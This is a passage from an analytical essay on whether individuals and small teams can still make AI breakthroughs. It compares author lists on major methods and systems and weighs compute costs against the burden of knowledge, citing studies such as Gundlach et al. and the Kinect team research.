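A rise in the age at which researchers publish their first major paper would be harder to attribute to authorship habits than a rise in team size, because adding a colleague's name to a paper doesn't make anyone older when they do their first important work. Some of the necessary records exist. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses public profiles to find researchers who began doctorates between 2019 and 2024, and follows their first three papers as lead author. Someone could extend this to earlier generations and measure the years from starting a doctorate to a first influential paper.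 They would have to include people who never reached a third paper, whom that study leaves out, because a heavier burden of knowledge might make them more likely to leave. A flat trend would not rule out a rising burden, though, since in Jones's model researchers can respond by specialising instead of training longer.

Movement between subfields is the most useful test of whether the burden of knowledge or custom explains AI's growing teams. Researchers with more to learn should stay within narrower areas, whereas gift authorship would put their names on papers outside their expertise and make them look broader. AI researchers certainly specialise. When Zhou and colleagues sorted AI papers into 150 topics, the topics had fewer authors in common than they would if authors were shuffled at random among papers. Li, Jin and colleagues measured how far the most prolific authors changed topics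 from one period to the next, and found similar, fairly low rates in all five subfields. But both results combine many years, so neither shows whether researchers are becoming narrower. The burden of knowledge becomes a much more likely cause if movement has fallen decade by decade, but custom is the better explanation if movement held steady while author lists doubled.

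## Who made the main methods and who made the main systems

Average team sizes give every paper equal weight, so they are a poor guide to the few papers that changed AI. The author lists on those papers are more useful.

Eight of the thirteen cases in the table are methods. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. Adam is an optimiser, an algorithm that uses those calculations to adjust the connections, and Muon is a newer optimiser. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise. The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all large language models. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question and reinforcing the better ones. The Tiny Recursive Model is a very small network that solves puzzles. The other five are systems, all language models.

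| Case | Year | Authors | Lead author at the time | Institution | Compute stated | Outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 3 | Senior professor | UC San Diego | None | No |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | Doctoral student | Toronto | 2 graphics cards, 5–6 days | Two of three |
| Adam | 2014 | 2 | Doctoral student | Amsterdam | None | Yes |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 4 | Postdoctoral researcher | Stanford | None | Partly |
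| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | Three years past doctorate | Google | 8 processors, 3.5 days | No |
| GRPO | 2024 | 11 | Student intern | DeepSeek | None | No |
| Muon | 2024 | 7 | Engineer without a doctorate | None | $175 for one large test | Yes |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 2025 | 1 | Established researcher | Samsung | 4 processors, 3 days | Borderline |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 4 | Researcher without a doctorate | OpenAI | 8 processors, 1 month | No |
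| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | Engineer without a doctorate | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 280 | No clear lead | OpenAI | None | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 200 | No clear lead | DeepSeek | 2.8 million processor-hours | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | over 3,000 | No clear lead | Google | Several clusters of 8,960 chips | No |

Seven of the eight method papers have ten or fewer authors, compared with only one of the five system papers. Only the Tiny Recursive Model has a single author. Papers by outsiders are rarer than papers by small groups. Adam is the best example of an outsider paper, because both its authors were doctoral students. AlexNet and diffusion models also had junior lead authors, but each had a professor as a co-author.

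### How the choice of cases affects the result

The table lists methods that most current models use or that opened a large line of research. It also lists Muon and the Tiny Recursive Model, two recent candidates for breakthroughs by very few people. Those two were included because their teams were small, so they don't show how common small teams are. Without them, small groups made five out of six methods.

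Famous methods also tend to have a clear first paper, which favours ideas that a few people can finish. Cleaner training data and more reliable hardware have improved AI enormously, but hundreds of people contributed to them and few readers could name a paper on either. Frontier laboratories publish less than they used to, and OpenAI never described in detail how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. Some of the most important recent methods may therefore have come from large teams whose work outsiders cannot examine.

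AI teams have grown by only 2–3% a year. Although author lists have grown everywhere and the systems are mostly newer than the methods, that rate is far too slow to explain why the systems have so many more authors. The three methods from 2024 and 2025 have 11, 7 and 1 authors, while the two systems from those years have about 200 and more than 3,000.

A partial check is to use a list of methods that somebody else chose. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the paper on the Tiny Recursive Model, cites nine papers as sources for the standard parts of that model and its predecessor, and for the algorithms that trained them. They include the papers on the transformer and Adam. Eight have between one and eight authors, and the median is two. The ninth has 67 authors and describes PaLM, a large Google language model, so it is a system paper that also popularised a small design choice.

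The paper with one author is by Noam Shazeer, who tested variations on one component of the transformer in 2020. Many large language models now use one of these variations. He offered no explanation for why they worked, crediting "divine benevolence". Shazeer worked alone on this paper, but he was an insider, a veteran Google engineer and a co-author of the transformer paper. The improvement was also modest, and arguably not a breakthrough.

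### Counting authors and counting contributors

An author list can overstate or understate how many people were responsible for a breakthrough. AlexNet has three authors. Ilya Sutskever, a doctoral student, pushed the idea of training a large network on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, also a doctoral student, wrote the code and made the training work. Geoffrey Hinton, their supervisor, had spent decades developing neural networks. Someone who thinks execution was decisive could call AlexNet a lone breakthrough by Krizhevsky. But he also needed the photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's group had collected and paid thousands of online workers to label, and none of those people are among the authors.

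"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, states that its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace the standard method, which processed text one word at a time, with attention, which lets a model compare all the words in a passage at once. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer devised several of the main components. The other four mainly tested variations and wrote software. Four people therefore did most of the inventing, though their design might have had little influence without thorough testing.

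Checking who did what matters even more for system papers. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, but its statement of contributions names seven people who built the model and its training software. Alec Radford worked on the training data with one of the seven, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving. If only this work counts as decisive, ten people did it, so GPT-3 just qualifies as a small-group breakthrough. The other authors mostly tested the model, studied its risks or advised.

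The later systems are harder to attribute to just ten people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 divides its contributors into teams for training, vision, testing, deployment and other work, and several of those teams have more than ten members. Google's list for Gemini 2.5 is nearly useless for assigning credit, since the first six authors' first names (Gheorghe, Eric, Mike, Ice, Noveen and Inderjit) have initials that spell "Gemini". The list has 3,000 names and may include many people whose absence would have changed nothing, but even if only one in fifty was indispensable, that would be 60 people.

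Long author lists therefore exaggerate a real gap in team size between methods and systems. The gap is also fairly recent. Four people made GPT-1 in 2018, and AlexNet was both a method and a trained system that won a major contest. The cost of building systems explains much of the change since then.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montréal, designed the Tiny Recursive Model for puzzles such as those in ARC, a set of tests François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for years.

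A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so one early mistake can ruin the rest. The Tiny Recursive Model instead drafts a complete answer and then revises it. It stores the question, the current answer and a set of numbers that serves as working notes. In each cycle it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles per round, for up to 16 rounds. The network has only two layers, but each round applies them 21 times (3 cycles × 7 updates), which is equivalent to one pass through 42 layers.

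The idea of looping through a small network came from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which nine other researchers had published a few months earlier. Their model had two networks and a justification drawn from neuroscience. To save memory, they trained it on only the last two of its six updates, assuming that its internal values had settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that they usually had not. Training on a whole cycle instead raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the two networks with one also helped.

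Her model has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with 27 million in its predecessor. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set, and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2, up from the predecessor's 40% and 5%. DeepSeek's R1, with almost 100,000 times as many parameters as her model, had solved 15.8% and 1.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, a general-purpose model, because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained hers specifically for these puzzles. xAI's Grok 4 had already scored higher than her model, with 66.7% and 16%.

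Training for ARC took four Nvidia H100 processors about three days. At a rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost less than $900, not counting the failed experiments. Mila, a research institute in Montréal, and Canada's public research computing alliance provided computing resources and technical help.

The method has not scaled up well so far. Adding layers made the results worse, and so did another common way of enlarging a network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the few training puzzles instead of learning the rules. The version that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes, so she used a different design for mazes and ARC. She also notes that the model can give only one answer to each question, so it can't yet handle tasks with many acceptable answers.

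Other researchers took the idea seriously. The Tiny Recursive Model paper won the top paper award in the 2025 ARC contest, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) cites about a dozen papers on such models. But the loop may not be the most important part. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small, ordinary transformer for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The transformer matched the Tiny Recursive Model's score on ARC-AGI-1 and nearly matched it on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde had graduated in engineering physics in 2023, so he is much closer to an outsider than Jolicoeur-Martineau, who had been publishing on AI since 2018.

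The Tiny Recursive Model is a method, and it is clearly the work of one person. Its author is debatably an outsider, since she worked at Samsung, which is not a frontier laboratory, but had a solid record. The model is not yet a breakthrough, because it has changed the work of only a small group of specialists and has had little visible effect on the main AI systems.

### Muon

Keller Jordan, an engineer without a doctorate, released Muon in 2024 through a blog post and a public code repository instead of a journal or conference. Muon is an alternative to Adam and its variant AdamW, which calculate the size of each connection's adjustment separately. Muon treats all the connections between two layers as one table of numbers, or matrix, and adjusts them together.

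Any change to a matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. In training, a few directions are usually far stronger than the rest, so the network learns the weaker ones slowly. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal. In symbols, it replaces the update M = USVᵀ, where S contains the strengths, with approximately UVᵀ.

Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut. After scaling the strengths so that none is above 1, it puts each strength s through the same formula five times:

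s → 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 1 ends at about 0.70, so the tenfold difference has almost disappeared. The calculation needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that their optimiser can learn as much from about 23% less data, while slowing each step by less than 3%. It cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 3.3 seconds to 2.6, and improved the record training speed for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 1.35. Jordan and colleagues also matched the largest version of GPT-2 with $175 of compute. The speed records are easy to check because they use public code and a fixed target, but many optimisers do well on small models and then fail on large ones.

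Muon did work on large models after other people modified it. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, adjusted the size of Muon's updates and later added a safeguard against unstable training. The blog post *muon optimizer for dummies* notes that developers have used the modified version on models with about a trillion parameters, thousands of times larger than those Jordan started with. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's settings and Moonshot's.

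Muon's benefit at that scale is less certain. Moonshot estimated that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tuned the competing optimisers more carefully and found that the speedup from Muon and similar methods shrank from 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Muon is probably a real but moderate improvement. It meets the definition of a breakthrough better than the Tiny Recursive Model does, because it has changed how at least one frontier laboratory trains its models.

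Jordan was the main inventor of Muon, but the repository credits seven people. Two of them, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, had suggested the kind of shortcut that made it fast. Muon is therefore a small-group method. It is also the best recent example of outsiders' work reaching frontier systems, although OpenAI soon hired Jordan. It shows how the usual division of labour can work, with seven people producing the method for very little money and a company with much more compute working out what was needed to use it at full scale.

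### The ARC Prize

If outsiders can still make breakthroughs, an open contest should be a good place to find one. The organisation ARC Prize started such a contest in 2024, with about $1 million in prizes, to test whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) needs new ideas. Entrants must publish their solutions to win. Their programs are tested offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't win by renting more computing power for the test, though the limit doesn't apply to their preparation.

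The contest soon attracted professionals. In 2024, the organisers were surprised by how many well-funded startups changed their plans to compete. The 2025 winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, were a small group but hardly outsiders, since both worked for the chipmaker NVIDIA. They scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 with a modified 4-billion-parameter language model.

Scores rose sharply in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that three other teams also passed the 85% target. There were 8,466 teams in total. Chen earned about $450,000 from the score and paper prizes. The winning entry is the strongest recent candidate for a lone result because only his name appears on it, but that doesn't prove nobody helped him. It is far too early to know whether his approach will change what other researchers do.

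At least some of the other leading entries depended heavily on systems built by large companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an openly available 176-billion-parameter Qwen language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Copies of the model write small programs to solve each puzzle and test them on the examples, and another copy checks and revises the results. Much of the work went into compressing the model to fit on four modest processors. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

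Entrants with more unusual ideas scored much lower. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When Case and Danger combined it with NVIDIA's winning entry from 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is respectable for two people and suggests the idea adds something, but it is about a third of Chen's score.

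A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a research company, won that part of the contest with a score of 72.56%.

Independent developers got ahead of the large companies on this test for a few months by writing better software around the companies' own models. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.51% on hidden games. According to *Tycho* (2026), entries by Rodionov and by Brown scored 98.97 and 99.86 out of 100 on the 25 public games in July, and a system called Tycho, using Anthropic's Opus 5, reached 100 later that month. Developers could study the public games in advance, which inflates these scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 on the same games in fewer moves than Tycho, with little added beyond a way to keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

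The contest is therefore good evidence that a few people can build an excellent specialised system on top of someone else's general one. It is weaker evidence that they can supply the new ideas the contest's founders hoped for, because most of the improvement after 2025 coincided with the arrival of much better base models.

### Methods that several groups found

Many of these methods had more than one discoverer. Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks with backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis. In 1985 Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris, published his own version, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams wrote the report that led to their 1986 paper. Backpropagation is either a lone discovery by a student or a small-group discovery led by a senior professor, depending on whom one credits. Werbos was first, but the 1986 paper has the better claim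 to be the breakthrough because his thesis had little influence at the time.

AlexNet had close rivals too. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had trained similar networks on graphics cards and won several image recognition contests in 2011. A month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation model that also stopped processing text one word at a time. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used a different approach to develop a method closely related to diffusion models. Muon's central step also had precedents. Shampoo, an optimiser that Google researchers published in 2018, does almost the same thing without its memory of earlier updates, and three researchers at the University of Southampton tried a similar method in 2022.

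Independent discovery of the same idea is common across science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Such lists exaggerate a little, because two ideas can look more alike in hindsight than they did at the time. The Facebook model, for instance, used a different mechanism from the transformer, and nobody can be sure that the Facebook researchers would have invented the transformer themselves.

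When several groups are close to a method, losing one of them causes only a short delay. Suppose five groups are looking for it, and each has a constant chance of success and would take ten years on average to find it. The first group to succeed will take about two years on average. Without that group, the other four would need another two and a half years on average. With fifty groups, the delay would be about ten weeks. As AI research grows, each discoverer therefore becomes easier to replace, even if discoverers are still individuals or small groups.

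Independent discovery makes it less likely that progress depends on one exceptional person, but it strengthens the case that small groups can make breakthroughs. A student working alone and a team of three both published backpropagation within a year of each other, so its discovery is hard to attribute to one team's luck.

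## Knowledge or computing power: which keeps small groups out?

DeepSeek-V3 has about 200 authors and Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. Small groups may be unable to build such systems because they lack the knowledge or because they can't pay for the compute.

### What each barrier predicts

If knowledge is the barrier, we would expect AI researchers to train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and to struggle wherever they work. A 25-year-old who joins a rich company would still need years of study before she could do much. If computing power is the barrier, we would expect her to do well soon after joining, and an equally able friend who stays outside to fail or choose problems that need less computing power.

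The main AI systems fit the compute explanation better than the knowledge one. The GPT-1 and GPT-3 papers had lead authors without doctorates, and the GRPO paper's lead author was a student intern. All of them worked at companies with a lot of compute. But those companies also employ experienced people, and a young researcher can rely on their knowledge, much as Jones's specialists rely on one another's. These cases are therefore weaker evidence against the knowledge explanation than they first appear.

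The years after 2012 provide a better test, because deep learning made some old expertise useless while increasing the need for compute. If knowledge had been the main barrier, universities with fewer experts should have caught up. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found instead that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences, and that the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities widened. They attribute that gap to compute, based on an analysis of the papers' text.

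Talent also moved to industry, which makes it harder to separate the effect of knowledge from that of computing power. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Some probably went for the computing power and others for the salaries, but both groups brought knowledge to firms that were also gaining processors.

### The compute divide

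*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models and looked at the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Universities made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone made around 81%. MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, who studied the same shift with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, as saying that the worry about academics getting "priced out" is "in fact happening".

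Industry's share has grown since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 (91.6%), companies and universities made five together, and universities made one alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them. The list covers trained models, so it is weak evidence of who invents methods. It would not include an optimiser such as Muon, however many companies used Muon.

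*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The main estimate covers hardware and energy for the final training run of 45 models, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to chart the cost of the most expensive run so far. In July 2026 that cost stood at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. It has about doubled each year, a little slower than the earlier 2.4-fold rate, though companies now disclose so little that the chart may be missing the most expensive runs.

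Frontier laboratories pay for more than the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably goes to serving customers, so it overstates the cost of research. But a rival with only enough money for one training run couldn't pay for the experiments that come before it.

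### Why a free cluster would not be enough

Compute also adds to the burden of knowledge. Besiroglu and colleagues list engineering expertise as a reason for the divide, separate from funding. A large model does not fit on one processor, so engineers have to split it across many, keep them working together, and step in when hardware fails during training. Universities rarely employ people who specialise in this, because doctoral students often work alone or in small teams.

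Staff are expensive as well. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff and AI chips each cost tens of millions of dollars. A lone researcher given free use of a huge cluster would still need colleagues to run it.

Some of the knowledge is also secret. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count, 80 came out without their training code and only four with fully open code. In Jones's theory, a newcomer can always catch up by studying longer, but nobody can study what a company refuses to publish. Secrecy may therefore exclude an outsider from a subject she could learn in only a few months. Scarce know-how delayed Ted Hoff's chip at Intel in much the same way.

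### Can small experiments identify a better method?

Someone with one processor can discover a better method only if its advantage shows up in small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether this happens in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach the same language model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

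The researchers took a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements, including the transformer design itself, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

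Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some improvements help more at larger scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They then compared how quickly each kind's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell as compute increased.

| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
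|---|---|
| Easy target (loss of 5.3) | 7.9 times |
| Harder target (loss of 4.4) | 29 times |
| Typical training budget of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Typical training budget of 2023 | 352 times |

The last row is for an early version of the transformer and extrapolates a very long way, to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. By contrast, most components invented after 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

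The arithmetic behind a growing advantage is simple. Loss has a floor that no model can get below, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of compute C. Suppose it shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. To match the old method, the new one then needs compute proportional to only C^(a/b), so its advantage grows in proportion to:

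C^(1 − a/b)

If a = 0.07 and b = 0.10, for example, the advantage grows as C^0.3, so it doubles each time compute increases tenfold. If the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁶ operations, the new one will be about 63 times as efficient at 10²².

A researcher who compared these methods only at 10¹⁶ operations would see no difference and might abandon the better one. Gundlach and colleagues warn about this and conclude that limits on compute hinder the discovery of methods as well as their use. They also say some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but give no confirmed example.

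Their own experiment suggests a way around the problem, though. They detected the transformer's steeper improvement using models with fewer than 30 million parameters, by testing several sizes and comparing the slopes. A small group could do the same with a new method. The transformer did not even need this comparison, since it was already almost eight times as efficient at the easy target. Its inventors trained it on eight processors in three and a half days.

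However, slopes are hard to measure accurately. In the illustration, if the exponent were 0.225 instead of 0.3, the advantage at 10²² operations would be 22 times, not 63. Researchers also have to tune each method separately at each size, or they may compare a well-tuned favourite with a poorly tuned alternative. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap. I trust the direction of their result much more than the figure of 352.

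Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it gave too little weight to data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the original experiments, and partly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and set up training, so more careful small experiments might have avoided some of it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules do about equally well within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but that the corrected rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

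A method can also look better in small tests than in larger ones, as Muon's shrinking speedup showed. Small experiments are therefore useful for finding promising methods but unreliable for choosing between them.

### Who gains from methods that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they can account for a gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. On a scale where every tenfold gain counts equally, the move from LSTMs to transformers makes up 72% of this, and adding the corrected rule for dividing the computing budget raises the share to 88%. If that is roughly right, two discoveries produced most of the gain, and they became more valuable each year because computing budgets kept growing.

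This makes a single discovery by a small group look more important, but most of the benefit goes to whoever has the largest budget. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. At the largest budgets, the gain from algorithms was thousands-fold or more. The transformer, introduced in a paper by eight people, widened the gap between rich laboratories and everybody else.

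The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning models that followed. It also measures only training efficiency. Some methods make training more stable, or let a model follow instructions, without reducing the number of operations, and nobody knows whether their advantage grows with compute in the same way.

### Cheaper AI and research without a cluster

Falling prices help small groups. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years.

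These are the costs of running a finished model, though, not of training a new one. Prices also fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, by about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold two years later. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the models cost to run. The best models are also getting more expensive to use, by between 3-fold and 18-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). A small group can therefore soon afford what the frontier laboratories could do last year, but keeping up with their latest models gets more expensive.

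Models a year behind the frontier are still very useful for research. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Anyone with such a card can examine a model's internals, retrain part of it or test a new idea on it. Academics were already working this way with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers on BERT and related models at the NeurIPS conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

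Some academics argue that important work doesn't need a giant cluster. Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities, point out that academic research covers a wider range of subjects, many of which need little compute. They say companies care more about small improvements in thoroughly explored areas, where there may be fewer new insights to find.

Their hardware data support this argument better than they seem to realize. Among 2,333 NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware that was, on average, five times as powerful as other teams'. But only about 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The other 70% could have done the same work at a well-funded university. The figures are five years old, and the gap at the top is certainly wider now, but companies evidently did most of their published research without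 a giant cluster.

Academics may also have chosen cheap subjects because they could not afford others. In the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. Maganur and Kejriwal report that academic institutions still produce the largest number of AI preprints, but academics may have left the most consequential problems to industry.

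Skill can also replace some compute in building systems. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built OLMo 3.1 Think with about 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, by carefully selecting and cleaning its training data. Stanford HAI calls the results comparable on several benchmarks, which is generous, at least in mathematics. An OLMo 3 model scored 78.1% on a 2025 competition test, while the four large commercial models in the same chart scored between 91% and 96%. The nonprofit's result is impressive for the money but still short of the frontier.

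### Finding, testing and building

Knowledge is a bigger barrier than computing power to finding a method, but not a very high one. A transformer needs about 10¹⁵ operations to reach the easy target in the LSTM comparison, which a modern AI processor can do in a few seconds. The inventor must know enough to have a good idea and test it fairly, and doctoral students have managed that repeatedly. But outsiders are unlikely to find methods for problems that appear only in enormous training runs, because they have no chance to see those problems.

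Compute is the barrier to proving that a method works at scale, but how much it matters depends on how much proof other people want. Suppose a processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Repeating a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations would take about 9,000 processor-hours and cost $27,000, which a research grant could cover. The largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and would cost about $1 billion at the same prices.

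A company may pay for that final test instead of the inventor, as Moonshot did with Muon. An inventor without compute therefore needs to persuade someone who has it, and the best way is probably a cheap, convincing result at medium scale. Personal contacts would help too, but Maganur and Kejriwal found that academics and industry researchers write papers together less often than they would if authors chose partners at random.

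Compute is the main barrier to building a leading system. Even with everything the frontier laboratories know, a small group would need hundreds of millions of dollars for one training run, and a group with that much money could hire people who have most of the knowledge it lacks. Waiting for prices to fall does not help much, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Only a far more efficient method would change this, and a few forecasters expect one that needs no more than a single consumer processor.

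The need for computing power excludes people outside well-funded labs more than it excludes small groups. By a narrow count, ten people did the decisive work on GPT-3, and they could do it because OpenAI paid for the processors.

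## Can one researcher with AI do the work of a team?

Jones's specialists need partners who know what they haven't learned, but an AI model might supply that knowledge instead. In the earlier example of the circle of knowledge, if AI let a researcher work competently across twice as much of the circle, she could finish twice as many of her ideas alone without extra study. She would save less study time if she first had to learn enough to check the AI's work.

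### What the Kinect did to research teams

Specialist knowledge has suddenly become easy to obtain before. In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion-sensing add-on for its Xbox 360 games console, and hackers soon released software that let other machines use it. Researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had previously had to write their own complex algorithms to process camera images, but now they could buy a Kinect instead.

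Florenta Teodoridis, a management scholar who also worked on the study of Soviet mathematics, examined what happened next in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*. The hack took researchers by surprise, so they could not have rearranged their teams in advance. She found that the cheap sensor took the place of specialists in motion sensing and brought in specialists from other areas, who worked with generalists. Easier access to expertise therefore changed who was on a team without making teams unnecessary.

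Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, followed individual researchers through the launch of the Kinect. Those who had never worked on motion sensing gained the most. They published more, on more varied topics, and moved further from their earlier work. One who had studied sound waves went on to detect seizures in infants by combining audio with video. The motion-sensing experts gained less, though the most specialised of them gained more than the rest. They seem to have spent the time they saved on new projects, such as diagnosing malaria from images.

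Generalists are especially quick to take up new tools. *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021) describes a study by Teodoridis and Frank Nagle in which researchers who had published on more diverse topics were three times as likely as specialists to use a new technology in their later work. If the same is true of AI, generalists are best placed to exploit it, but they are a shrinking share of scientists.

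A language model may affect teams more than the Kinect did. The Kinect replaced a single specialism, so researchers still needed someone to connect that specialism with others. A language model covers nearly every field to some extent and can make some of those connections itself.

### One person with AI against a pair without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, directly compared individuals using AI with teams working without it. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

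Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, the researchers tended to propose technical ideas and the commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with it, people from both departments proposed a balance of the two. The AI apparently supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have known, as one would expect if AI lightens the burden of knowledge.

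Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned people at random, so AI very likely caused the difference. Once AI was available, a second person added little to the average idea, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas ranked in the top tenth, and breakthroughs depend on the best ideas. Inventing a consumer product in a workshop also takes far less knowledge than reaching the frontier of a science.

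### Team size since ChatGPT

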